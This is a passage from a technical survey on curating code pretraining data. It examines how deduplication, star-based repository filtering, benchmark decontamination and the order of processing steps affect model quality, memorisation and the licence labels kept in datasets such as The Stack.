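The best-known counterexample comes from FineWeb, a dataset of web pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) started with 96 web crawls spanning about ten years, which contained 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They first removed near-duplicates across all the crawls, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens of this data, did little better than models trained without deduplication. They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on this version did better and matched those trained on RefinedWeb, a strong existing dataset.

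To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplication across all crawls had removed about 90% of it, mostly pages that also appeared in later crawls. A model trained on the 31 billion tokens that remained did worse than one trained on the removed pages after those were deduplicated against one another. The remaining pages contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. Good pages tend to stay online and appear in many crawls, so keeping only one copy of each page gives junk more weight. The team suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of pages, and that deduplicating clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

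*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, used duplicate counts as a signal of quality. It kept one document per cluster of duplicates, recorded the cluster's size, and repeated some documents according to these counts. This improved results even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no gain.

Another approach is to remove repeated passages instead of whole documents. In small experiments, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) found that MinHash alone did not work as well as removing exact repeated passages, and that combining the two brought no significant further gain. Wang, Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison at the technology company Tencent, described in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026). They trained 30-billion-parameter models on 295 billion tokens from differently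 deduplicated versions of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. The scores are averages over eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Deduplication of FineWeb-Edu | Tokens left | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further deduplication | 6.28 trillion | 51.89 |
| Whole documents only | 1.01 trillion | 51.51 |
| Documents, then one copy of each passage | 0.80 trillion | 52.14 |
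| Documents, then exact passages within separate parts of the corpus | 0.94 trillion | 52.79 |
| Documents, then a variable number of copies | 0.91 trillion | 52.90 |

The variable rule keeps more copies of passages that are short or fairly rare. For a passage of L characters that appears C times, the number of copies to keep is

$$T(C,L) = \left\lceil 1 + \left(C \cdot 0.97^{\,C-1} - 1\right)\max\left(0,\,1 - \tfrac{L}{512}\right) \right\rceil$$

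The software keeps seven copies of a 64-character passage that appears ten times, but only one copy if the passage appears 200 times. It also keeps only one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. The final corpus can contain more copies because the software skips very short deletions to avoid breaking up the text.

Removing whole documents lowered the average by 0.38 points, in line with FineWeb's result. The variable rule beat keeping one copy of each passage by 0.76 points, although both found duplicates the same way. It beat removing exact duplicate passages within separate parts of the corpus by only 0.11 points, which is too small a difference to show that either is better.

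Wang and colleagues also tested their method on 562 billion tokens of web pages that contain code. Removing about a tenth of the data raised the average over five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40. The score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, rose from 51.53 to 57.06. The baseline had no further deduplication, so the comparison doesn't show whether the variable rule beats simpler methods on code.

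It is unclear from these results whether keeping one file per duplicate cluster, as The Stack v3's training subset does, is best for code. A file that hundreds of projects copy may be especially useful, or it may be boilerplate that their tools generated. The experiments on how many copies to keep used web text, so they don't show which effect is stronger in source code. Developers could test this with the full v3 corpus.

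### Benchmark answers that survive deduplication

Duplicates can also inflate scores by putting test answers in the training data. Kocetkov and colleagues cite Allamanis's finding that code duplication can greatly inflate measured performance. Deduplicating the training corpus doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves in benchmark answers that appear only once.

Developers therefore search for benchmark material separately, a step called decontamination. For *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, the team removed any file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. This removed 907 of the 404,720 files left after exact deduplication, or 0.22%. Of the removed files, 380 matched the same common PHP code for splitting a list. Most of the matches were probably ordinary code, not copied answers, but the team preferred removing too many files to leaving benchmark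 solutions in.

Contamination is harder to remove when a corpus includes repositories' full histories. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models must fix real bugs from 12 Python projects, and the correct answers are the fixes the projects' programmers made. Chopra traced 2,229 of these fixes through later versions of the files they changed, and counted a version as containing a fix if it included at least 90% of the fix's substantive added lines verbatim.

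The median fix appeared in 18 later versions on the project's main line of development, and in 24 when Chopra included other branches. About 64% of fixes appeared in at least ten later versions. The test is less reliable for the 23% of fixes with only one or two substantive lines, because those lines sometimes appeared in the file before the fix. Chopra did not measure how much these copies raise benchmark scores.

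Exact deduplication misses these later versions, and near-duplicate removal still leaves one file from each cluster. That file usually contains the fix if it is the newest, but may not if it is chosen arbitrarily. Chopra estimates that 77% of the later versions are similar enough to the fixed file to join its cluster. The others could form further clusters, each of which would also keep one file.

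A separate search for the text of the fixes would find all of these versions if it covered every version and branch in the corpus. If developers delete the matches before deduplication and then keep the newest remaining version, the corpus retains the file roughly as it was before the fix. If they search after deduplication, they delete the surviving copy, and at most some older, dissimilar versions remain. A snapshot corpus can also contain the fix if the snapshot is more recent than the fix.

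## Does selecting repositories by stars improve a model?

Star filtering keeps only code from repositories with a minimum number of stars, on the assumption that popular projects contain better code. In the best-documented test of that assumption, a model trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars was worse at writing code than one trained without the filter. Having less training data probably explains only part of the difference. A later experiment had a similar result. The Stack v3 sets a minimum star count only for forks.

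### Why early datasets used stars

Star counts are public, so developers can use them to choose repositories before downloading any code. *Public Git Archive* (2018), a collection of 182,014 highly starred repositories for research on software, treated the count as a proxy for public awareness and quality. *The Pile* (2021), a text dataset for training language models, included only repositories with more than 100 stars. Its developers followed the example of WebText, a set of web pages that OpenAI had selected by votes on Reddit. Even with this filter, they collected 631 GiB of code, so they kept a random 95 GiB to limit the size of the dataset.

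*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) describes PolyCoder, a model trained on GitHub repositories with at least 50 stars in 12 programming languages. The team took the most popular repositories in each language, up to about 25,000, so that the most common languages would not dominate. This gave 147,095 repositories. The team also had to limit the amount of data because it trained the model on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

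Stars are only loosely related to the quality of code. For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente asked 4,370 developers why they had recently starred one of the 5,000 most-starred repositories. Of the 791 who replied, 52.5% wanted to show appreciation, 51.1% wanted to find the project again later, and 36.7% had used or were using it (some gave several reasons). None of these reasons requires having read the code. Almost three-quarters said they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project, which probably helps popular projects stay popular. Borges and Valente also found that promotion on social media matters a great deal to a project's popularity, and warned researchers that selecting by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones.

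Popular repositories also contain different kinds of software from the rest of GitHub. About 79% of the 5,000 were libraries, frameworks or programming tools. All 5,000 had at least 1,596 stars, so a threshold of five would select a broader range of repositories, but it may still shift a corpus towards these kinds of software.

### The SantaCoder experiment

Ben Allal and colleagues tested star filtering with the same 1.1-billion-parameter design and the same 268 GB of code as in their deduplication experiment. The baseline model was trained on all of the data, and another was trained on only the 83 GB from repositories with at least five stars. The team thought fewer than five stars would not indicate popularity. Raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data. Each model processed 118 billion tokens during training. The table shows how much data the filter kept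 and how the scores changed, in percent.

| Language | Data kept | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@100 | Missing line reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 33 | 35 → 30 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 54 |
| JavaScript | 25 | 33 → 30 | 64 → 59 | 61 → 57 |
| Python | 35 | 36 → 31 | 67 → 63 | 42 → 37 |

Ben Allal and colleagues reported losses of 3 to 6 points for pass@100 and 5 to 11 points for filling in missing lines, slightly more than the losses calculated from the rounded scores. At pass@1, the model lost 2 to 4 points on HumanEval and 3 to 6 on MBPP. Some of these losses are large relative to the model's low scores. In JavaScript, for example, HumanEval pass@1 fell from 12% to 8%.

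The star-filtered model was slightly better at describing what a Python function does, scoring 18.04 for word overlap with the original descriptions, compared with 17.67 without the filter. The team thought models trained on a higher proportion of Python did better on this test, and the star filter had raised that proportion from 28% to 32%.

All of these results come from one training run with the filter and one without it, so they are not independent. Still, the filter lowered every score for writing code in all three languages.

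### Was the filtered dataset too small?

The star filter removed 69% of the data, far more than any other filter Ben Allal and colleagues tried, so the model may have done worse only because it was trained on fewer files. They note that the two models' HumanEval scores diverged early in training, which suggests that the smaller dataset was not the only cause.

The strength of this reply depends on how soon the model began repeating the smaller dataset. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes a later model trained on 35 billion tokens in about two passes over 60 GB of Python, or roughly 3.5 bytes per token. At this rate, the star-filtered data contained about 24 billion tokens, so SantaCoder's star-filtered model trained for about five passes over it. The baseline model trained for about one and a half passes over its data.

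The first pass over the smaller dataset therefore ended about a fifth of the way through training. Until then, both models had trained on the same amount of code without repeating any files. Any gap between them that opened before that point must come from chance or from which files the filter kept, while a later gap could also come from repetition.

The results for each language also suggest that the filtered dataset's smaller size was not the main cause of the worse results. JavaScript lost the largest share of its data, but its score for filling in missing lines fell the least. Python made up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the original, so the star-filtered model processed more Python in total, but it did worse on the Python benchmarks.

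For a clearer answer, the team could have trained another model on a random 83 GB of the unfiltered data, with the same mix of languages as the star-filtered set, for the same 118 billion tokens. Comparing this model with the baseline would show the effect of having less data, and comparing it with the star-filtered model would show the effect of choosing by stars. Repeating this with several random samples would also show how much the scores vary by chance.

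If the star-filtered model beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size, filtering by stars would be useful to a developer who can only use a small corpus, even though it is worse than keeping all the data.

### Later experiments

*OpenCoder* repeated the test with two models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same five-star threshold. The model trained on unfiltered data again did better on the benchmarks. The star-filtered model had a lower training loss, and the paper suggested that starred code is of higher quality but less varied. A plot of the files by content showed that the star-filtered set covered a narrower range. The paper did not describe a matched-size control either.

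The lower loss is weak evidence of quality, because each model's loss was measured on its own training data. Uniform code is easier to predict than varied code, whether or not it is good, and code becomes easier to predict once a model has been trained on it.

The loss of variety may explain the lower scores. Many programmers publish short exercises like those in HumanEval and MBPP in repositories that nobody stars. OpenCoder's developers found a lot of well-structured code with substantial algorithms in what appear to be the discarded files. For the last phase of training, they added synthetic code and files containing terms such as `leetcode`, a website for programming exercises. Scores fell sharply when they left these additions out. Starred code might still be better for teaching a model to work on large projects, an ability these benchmarks do not measure.

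Some evidence favours star filtering, but it comes from a test of several rules at once. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open text corpus of three trillion tokens, reports the effect of adding a second set of code-cleaning rules to an initial set. The second set removed repositories with few or no stars, files with too few or too many comments, and web pages with little text. Models trained on data cleaned with both sets predicted code better and did better on the paper's other tests, but any of the added rules could have caused the improvement. *Dolma* attributes the second set to StarCoder, although the description of StarCoder's data processing does not mention a star filter.

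Developers can also filter by the quality of each file. *Seed-Coder* (2025) used a language model to rate code files from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters to predict these ratings across all its GitHub data. Removing only the lowest-scoring files, about 10% of the total, left about a trillion tokens in 89 languages. Unlike a star filter, this method can keep a good file from an unknown repository and drop a bad one from a famous repository. However, it depends on what the first model rates as good code, and scoring every file takes much more computation than looking up a star count.

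### Where stars still matter in 2026

Repositories with no stars are eligible for The Stack v3, and its training subset includes a music survey and an exercise in building a navigation bar. Stars matter mainly for near-duplicate files, where Hugging Face keeps the copy from the most-starred repository. OpenCoder's developers also preferred the most-starred copy, despite their own results on star filtering.

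These choices are compatible because a star filter removes code that exists only in unpopular repositories, while a keep rule removes a file only if the corpus contains others like it. The SantaCoder result is not evidence for or against v3's keep rule, since neither experiment compared different ways of choosing which copy to keep. That comparison would be easier to interpret than a test of star filtering, because any rule that keeps one file per cluster leaves the same number of files.

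The five-star minimum for forks avoids collecting many copies that differ little from the original. It also excludes forks that continue an abandoned project but have fewer than five stars. Developers cannot recover these forks even from the full v3 corpus, because the crawler never downloaded them. Copies that GitHub does not label as forks can enter the corpus with any number of stars.

StarCoder's developers gave the star count to the model instead of using it to remove files. They placed the repository name, file name and star count before the code, each with a 20% chance, so about half of the files had none of the three. This allowed the model to work without that information. They also grouped the star counts into five ranges, from zero to more than a thousand, so that the model would not learn exact numbers.

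Software researchers still use minimum star counts. *SIEVE* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) presents a tool that builds collections of functions and classes from GitHub repositories, by default only those with at least ten stars. For a small research sample, avoiding abandoned or trivial projects may matter more than keeping variety, though the conclusions may then not apply to ordinary code.

### Fake stars

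Some repositories gain stars from accounts that have no real interest in them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes StarScout, a tool that searches GitHub's records for unusual patterns of starring. It found six million suspected fake stars in activity from 2019 to 2024. The stars are called suspected because StarScout infers from behaviour that they are fake. The accounts and repositories involved typically had little other meaningful activity.

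Fake starring increased rapidly in 2024. Most of the fake stars promoted short-lived repositories containing phishing malware. The rest mostly promoted AI or blockchain projects, software tools, and tutorials or demonstrations. Fake stars attracted real attention for less than two months and later became a liability for the repository.

The fake-star data end before Hugging Face's crawl in August 2025, so they do not show how many fake stars influenced v3. The malicious repositories were short-lived, so many may have disappeared by then, but a repository needs very few fake stars to pass a five-star threshold.

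v3's keep rule could also let a malicious copy replace an original file. Suppose a library has 40 stars and no copy has more. Someone could copy it, add a few malicious lines to one file, and buy 50 stars. If the altered file were still similar enough to join the original's cluster, the rule would keep it and drop the original. The fake-star campaigns in the study seem to have targeted people, not training data, but the same stars would affect both. Hugging Face warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

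The star counts in v3 are not enough to detect this, because Hugging Face recorded only each repository's total at the time of the crawl, without the dates or the accounts behind it. For v1, Hugging Face's *the stack dedup* also includes the dates of the first and last recorded star events for the most-starred repository containing each file. A developer looking for sudden bursts of stars would need the full star history from another source, such as GH Archive.

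### Stars and licences

Star filtering could also change the mix of licences in a corpus, but neither the SantaCoder nor the OpenCoder experiment measured this or how often starred and unstarred repositories state a licence. SantaCoder's data was all permissively licensed before the team applied the filter, and OpenCoder's developers compared only loss, benchmark scores and the variety of the files.

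Starred repositories probably state a licence more often, because people who want others to use their code have a reason to add one. The two earlier estimates of unlicensed repositories offer some indirect support, since the lower one came from a sample weighted towards large and long-lived projects. However, size and age are poor substitutes for stars. In an earlier study of 2,500 popular projects, Borges and Valente found no correlation between a repository's age and its stars.

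A minimum star count doesn't guarantee that a repository has a licence. Rahman and colleagues provide a separate, optional filter that excludes repositories without a suitable licence, a published release or at least two contributors.

Researchers could measure the relationship between stars and licensing with the full v3 corpus, in which Hugging Face records a licence label and the repository's star count for each file. They could group repositories by stars and calculate the share of each group that has a permissive licence. Counting repositories instead of files would prevent a few very large projects from dominating the result. The corpus excludes files with copyleft and other non-permissive licences, so it could not show whether those licences are more common among popular projects.

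Even if starred repositories usually have licences, v3's keep rule can favour an unlicensed copy, as it does with the famous application in the earlier example.

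## How far does deduplication reduce memorisation?

In a 2021 experiment, removing duplicates from a large collection of web pages cut the text that a language model copied word for word about tenfold. Later experiments confirmed that the number of copies in the training data strongly affects memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of that data exactly or almost exactly. But near-duplicate removal works on whole files, so it leaves passages that many different files share. Models trained on deduplicated code still reproduce some of it, and sometimes they write different code with the same logic as a function in the training data.

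### Measuring memorisation

The usual test for memorisation gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether the model continues it correctly. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains s directly after some string p of k tokens, and the model produces s when given p. They used continuations of 50 tokens, about 127 characters on average, and greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token.

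A model can continue a passage correctly without having memorised it. Given the first line of the `mean` function from the earlier example, any good code model would write something very close to the rest. To estimate how much text is predictable in this way, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had been trained on them.

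The result also depends on the length of the prompt. The largest model in the experiment, with six billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A test with short prompts therefore misses much of what a model has memorised. Carlini and colleagues cite a study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which reproduced training code mostly when the prompt contained long excerpts very similar to that code. A programmer editing a copied library file would supply that kind of prompt.

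Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas chatbots and coding assistants often choose tokens partly at random. Some researchers therefore calculate the probability that the model produces the exact continuation, as El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) do in *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs*. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

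$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1})$$

If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, but random sampling does so only about once in 200 attempts. But if 49 tokens are certain and, at the remaining position, the correct token has a probability of 0.4 and an incorrect one has 0.6, greedy decoding always fails and sampling succeeds 40% of the time.

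### Copy counts in web text

The factor of ten comes from Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4, a collection of 360 million web documents: the original, one with near-duplicate documents removed (about 3% of documents), and one with repeated passages of at least 50 tokens removed (about 7% of tokens). Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt, and the team counted the tokens that belonged to a 50-token run copied exactly from the training data.

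| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

After one pass over the data, deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 or 14, depending on the method. After two passes, the factors were 6 and 9.

Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents. When the document had duplicates, the model trained on the original data closely matched the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data copied less, but still copied more from documents that originally had duplicates than from unique ones. The team took this as a sign that stricter deduplication might be necessary.

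Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that, without prompting, models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Reducing a passage from ten copies to one therefore cuts how often a model generates it by much more than a factor of ten.

They also generated a million texts from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character sequences from its training data, and the one trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Because this result comes from the same models, it is not an independent replication.

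Carlini and colleagues found a less steep relationship in models trained on The Pile. For sequences with 2 to 900 copies, the share that a model could complete rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the copy count, so each doubling added a similar number of percentage points. The two findings are compatible because Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a sequence appears in unprompted output, which can grow a thousandfold, while Carlini and colleagues measured a share that cannot exceed 100%.

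Larger models also memorise more. On a sample weighted towards repeated text, a model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the sequences. A developer who deduplicates a corpus and then trains a much larger model on it may therefore see little overall reduction in memorisation.

### Unique files and repeated passes

Models can memorise text that has no duplicates. The 68,090 sequences in the experiment by Kandpal and colleagues came from a corpus without exact repeats of that length, although near-copies may have remained. They also cite research in which the most strongly memorised texts were unusual and simple enough to learn from a single example.

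Even a unique file appears in training more than once if the developer makes several passes over the corpus. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the expected number of regenerated sequences, whether the sequences had many copies or few. Deduplication makes a corpus smaller, so a developer with a fixed training budget passes over it more often, about twice as often in the 2022 experiment on The Stack. If the same tripling applied there, deduplication would still make the model much less likely to regenerate a file reduced from 400 copies to one, but more likely to regenerate a file that never had a copy. The threefold increase was measured in a small model trained on web text, so the size of the effect in code models is uncertain.

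### Near-copies that escape the threshold

Altered copies also contribute to memorisation. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) added artificial 100-token passages, along with altered copies of them, to the training data of four small language models. They then tested how well the models' probabilities could be used to tell these passages from similar ones left out of the data. They repeated the experiment with exact copies so that they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

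A 100-token copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half of the tokens replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Copies whose replacements preserved the meaning contributed only slightly more than copies with random replacements, so the effect came mostly from shared wording.

Near-duplicate removal can miss copies that substantially affect memorisation. Suppose that 10 of a file's 100 tokens change at random positions. Each run of five tokens, or shingle, stays unchanged with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the two versions share about 57 of their 96 shingles. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.42, and a filter with a threshold of 0.7 keeps both. If the ten changed tokens are adjacent, only 14 shingles differ, the similarity is about 0.75, and the filter keeps only one version. The filter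 is therefore more likely to miss a copy with scattered edits, such as a variable renamed throughout the file, than one with a single rewritten block.

Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a text corpus whose developers had already removed duplicate documents. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies also had, on average, 3,000 near-copies with at most a tenth of their tokens changed. If each near-copy counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy and the effects add up at this scale, the near-copies contribute at least as much to memorisation as 1,800 exact copies would, which is more than the 1,000 exact copies contribute.

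### Repeated passages inside different files

Most of the 1,000 exact copies survived in SlimPajama because they were passages inside documents that otherwise differed. The same happens in code, where Chopra found that 4.5% of a typical repository's source was still in repeated passages after near-duplicate removal. That figure is a lower bound, and it covers only repeats within one repository. The passages were at least 128 bytes long, which is close to the average length of the continuations that Carlini and colleagues tested, so they are long enough to count as memorised if a model reproduces them.

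Licence headers are a common example. Suppose 4,000 different source files begin with the same licence notice of 104 words, which gives 100 shingles. Each file also has 400 shingles of its own code. Any two of these files share 100 of their 900 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.11, so near-duplicate removal keeps both. Now suppose one of the files, a parser, has 399 near-identical copies in other projects, all with the same header. The table shows how many copies of each text the corpus contains at each stage.

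| Text | Before deduplication | After near-duplicate removal | After also removing repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence header | 4,399 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Parser's code | 400 | 1 | 1 |

Near-duplicate removal deletes 99.75% of the copies of the parser's code but only 9% of the copies of the header. If all 4,000 files had five copies each, it would delete a larger share of the headers, reducing them from 20,000 to 4,000, and leave one copy of each program. The header would still appear far more than 900 times, the highest count Carlini and colleagues measured, while the parser would be in the range where models rarely reproduce text unprompted.

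Very short files, however, can form a duplicate cluster because they share a long header, even if their code has nothing in common. If two files have the same 100-shingle header and n unique shingles each, their similarity is 100/(100 + 2n), which is at least 0.7 when n is 21 or less. Different headers can also prevent real copies from being detected. If the same 400-shingle program appears under two completely different 100-shingle headers, the similarity is 400/600, or 0.67, so deduplication keeps both versions.

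Removing repeated passages would solve the memorisation problem for the header, but 3,999 of the files would lose their licence notice. Lee and colleagues warned about this effect in web text, where the same attribution often appears in many documents. Removing repeated passages may delete only the attribution, so the model learns the content without it. Near-duplicate removal keeps the notice in each surviving file, but the model then trains on the notice thousands of times.

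The header in this example is identical everywhere, but real notices often include a year and the copyright holder's name. These details vary between projects while the legal wording stays the same. A model therefore has many more chances to memorise the wording than any particular name.

### Evidence from code models

Kandpal and colleagues (2022) left open whether duplication explains memorisation in code as well as it does in prose. A 2025 survey, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, still described it as uncertain whether the effect of duplication differs between the two. The 2022 experiment on The Stack trained models with and without near-duplicates but compared them only on benchmarks. More recent studies measure how much memorisation remains in models trained on deduplicated code, but not how much deduplication reduced it.

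*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) further trained six code models, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters, on 1,346 Python files from 25 repositories, all created after the newest model's release so that none of the models could have trained on them before. The study removed exact duplicates and near-duplicates, trained for six passes, and tested 3,000 snippets by giving the model 50 tokens and checking the next 50.

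The models still memorised some of the code. They memorised frequent and highly predictable snippets most, a description that fits licence notices well, and memorisation increased with model size and as training went on. Six passes over a small dataset make memorisation more likely than the one or two passes common with a large corpus, so the results are little evidence of how often a model like StarCoder would reproduce a given file.

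Catal and colleagues then tried differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds random noise. It substantially reduced memorisation of every type of snippet, with little harm to the models' ability to write working code. But it does not replace deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues point out that the method limits the effect of each example separately, so many near-identical examples can still have a large combined effect. The 4,000 headers in the example above would count as parts of 4,000 separate examples.

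In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested StarCoder and CrystalCoder, another model trained on StarCoder's data. BigCode had removed near-duplicates from that data at the 0.7 threshold. The researchers compared each model with an earlier version that had not yet gone through the last stage of training, and counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not. By this measure, the models had memorised between 0.4% and 0.8% of the sampled Python functions nearly word for word.

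These percentages probably understate StarCoder's total memorisation. Its earlier version had already trained on the same Python files, and functions that version could already reproduce were not counted. The comparison therefore measures only the memorisation added by about two more passes over those files.

### The same logic in different code

Tests that compare text miss a memorised function if the model has rewritten it with new variable names or a different structure. Meeus and colleagues call this kind of reproduction functional memorisation and tested for it by running the code. They first used a language model to select functions with meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules, because reproducing these would matter most to their owners. They then gave each code model the opening line of each function and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, but no description of what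 the function should do.

An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the generated ones on about ten different inputs. It compared the returned values, errors, changes to files and other effects. A function counted as functionally memorised under three conditions:

- The later model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text had little overlap with the original's.
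- The earlier model's version did not behave like the original.

Depending on the model and programming language, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three criteria. Using the same comparison between model versions, the rate of nearly word-for-word copying was 0.3% to 1.0%. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote a differently structured function that gave the same result on 80% of the inputs, while the function written by the earlier version of the model matched on none. A model would be unlikely to produce such arbitrary values without having trained on them.

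Comparing text and running the code find mostly different functions. For OLMo-3-32B, comparing text missed 92.2% of the functions that running the code identified. Of the functions with high textual overlap, 66.9% did not behave like the originals, often because the shared text was boilerplate or comments.

Some of the apparent functional memorisation may be improved programming skill. The last stage of training included code other than the sampled functions, and a model that gets better at programming will solve more problems without having memorised the solutions. Selecting functions with specific logic and withholding descriptions of them makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The selection also means that the percentages do not apply to code in general.

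Functional memorisation was associated with duplicates that had similar meaning but different text. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had, on average, 83 such duplicates in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The functions reproduced only in behaviour had fewer than one textual near-duplicate each. Functions it reproduced with similar text had about five textual near-duplicates, compared with 0.2 for those it did not reproduce.

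This may be compatible with the finding by Shilov and colleagues that shared wording matters much more than shared meaning, because they measured memorisation of a passage's exact text. A reworded version gives a model little help with that, but many reworded versions could still teach it the underlying logic. The association does not prove that these versions cause functional memorisation, since a common task has many implementations and may also be easier to learn.

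Meeus and colleagues suggest removing duplicates in meaning as well as in text, but they did not retrain a model to test this. It would also delete independently written solutions to the same problem, reducing the variety that the star-filtering experiments suggest is valuable. They tested methods that suppress memorised functions after training, and all of them made the models somewhat less useful.

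### Less copying, but no attribution

Code that a model copies word for word may come with licence conditions. Deduplication makes such copying rarer, which lowers the risk that a programmer unknowingly breaks those conditions. The risk falls most for code that many projects had copied, and little or not at all for code that appeared only once before deduplication.

Deduplication does not show the programmer where the remaining copied passages came from. A model that reproduces the parser in the example from its one surviving copy may not reproduce the licence notice with it. Even if it does, the notice is weak evidence of origin, because the same words appeared above 3,999 other programs in the training data. If the model rewords a function, the source is even harder to trace, because a search for matching text will probably not find the original.

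## How can deduplication hide where a file came from and how it is licensed?

When several projects contain nearly the same file, deduplication keeps one copy, along with that project's name and licence label. That project may have copied the file from an author who set stricter terms. Licence filters and removal requests also delete copies, so which copy remains, if any, depends on the order of these steps as well as on the rule for choosing between duplicates.

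### One file in four repositories

Suppose that a programmer writes a date parser and publishes it under the GPL. Three other projects copy the file with small edits, so that all four versions fall into one duplicate cluster:

- The original repository has 9,000 stars and a GPL licence.
- A web application has 4,000 stars and no licence.
- A small library has 300 stars and an MIT licence for the whole repository.
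- A personal project has 2 stars and an MIT licence, and its owner has asked the dataset's developers to remove it.

The GPL doesn't allow people who copy a file to drop its terms or replace them with the MIT licence. A corpus builder who accepts permissive and unlicensed code but rejects copyleft code could get three different results.

| Order of steps | What remains in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Licence filter, then The Stack v3's keep rule | The application's copy, labelled as having no licence |
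| Licence filter, then The Stack v2's optional ranking | The library's copy, labelled MIT |
| Most-starred copy, then licence filter | Nothing |

If the licence filter runs first, it deletes the original. The v3 rule then keeps the application's copy, which has the most stars of those remaining. The optional ranking in v2's software compares licences before stars, so it keeps the library's copy. But Lozhkov and colleagues say the v2 rule ignored licences, favoured repositories with more stars and forks, and used the latest commit date to break ties. Under that rule, v2 would also keep the application's copy.

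If deduplication runs before the licence filter and keeps the copy with the most stars, it keeps the GPL original and removes the other three copies. The licence filter then removes the original, leaving nothing from the cluster in the corpus.

The owner's removal request does not change any of these results, because the personal project has the fewest stars and its copy would have been dropped anyway. In the first two cases, the corpus still contains almost the same text under someone else's name.

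Choosing by stars first works here only because the original is the most popular copy. If the original had 1,000 stars, deduplication would keep the application's copy, which would pass the licence filter. This order can also delete permissively licensed code. If a GPL application with 9,000 stars includes an MIT library file from a repository with 40, deduplication keeps the application's copy, and the licence filter then removes it. Stars don't indicate who wrote a file, so neither order reliably finds the licence its author chose.

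### The order used for The Stack v3

Hugging Face's documentation for v3's training subset lists licence detection and the exclusion of non-permissive files before near-duplicate removal, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* gives the same order. Hugging Face derived the subset from the full corpus, which contains no files labelled non-permissive, so the GPL original could not have become the surviving copy even if the team had formed the clusters earlier. In the example, v3 keeps the application's copy and records the application's repository, its commit and the label "no licence".

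Within a single repository, Hugging Face combines conflicting licence information. If the top folder has a GPL licence and a subfolder has an MIT licence, the software assigns both to the files in the subfolder and excludes them because the licences conflict. The documentation describes no similar check across repositories, and a GPL licence on the original of a file in another repository has no effect on whether the copy is excluded.

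According to Hugging Face, the first version of The Stack treated a file as permissively licensed if at least one repository containing an exact copy had a permissive licence. The dataset would therefore include a GPL file if a permissively licensed repository contained an identical copy. When several qualifying repositories contained the file, the dataset's main source field showed only the first in alphabetical order, regardless of who wrote the file.

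### What disappears with the other copies

In the example, the licence filter, not deduplication, removes the GPL original and its label, because it checks each repository separately. Even without near-duplicate removal, the corpus would still contain the application's and the library's copies, and neither would have a GPL label.

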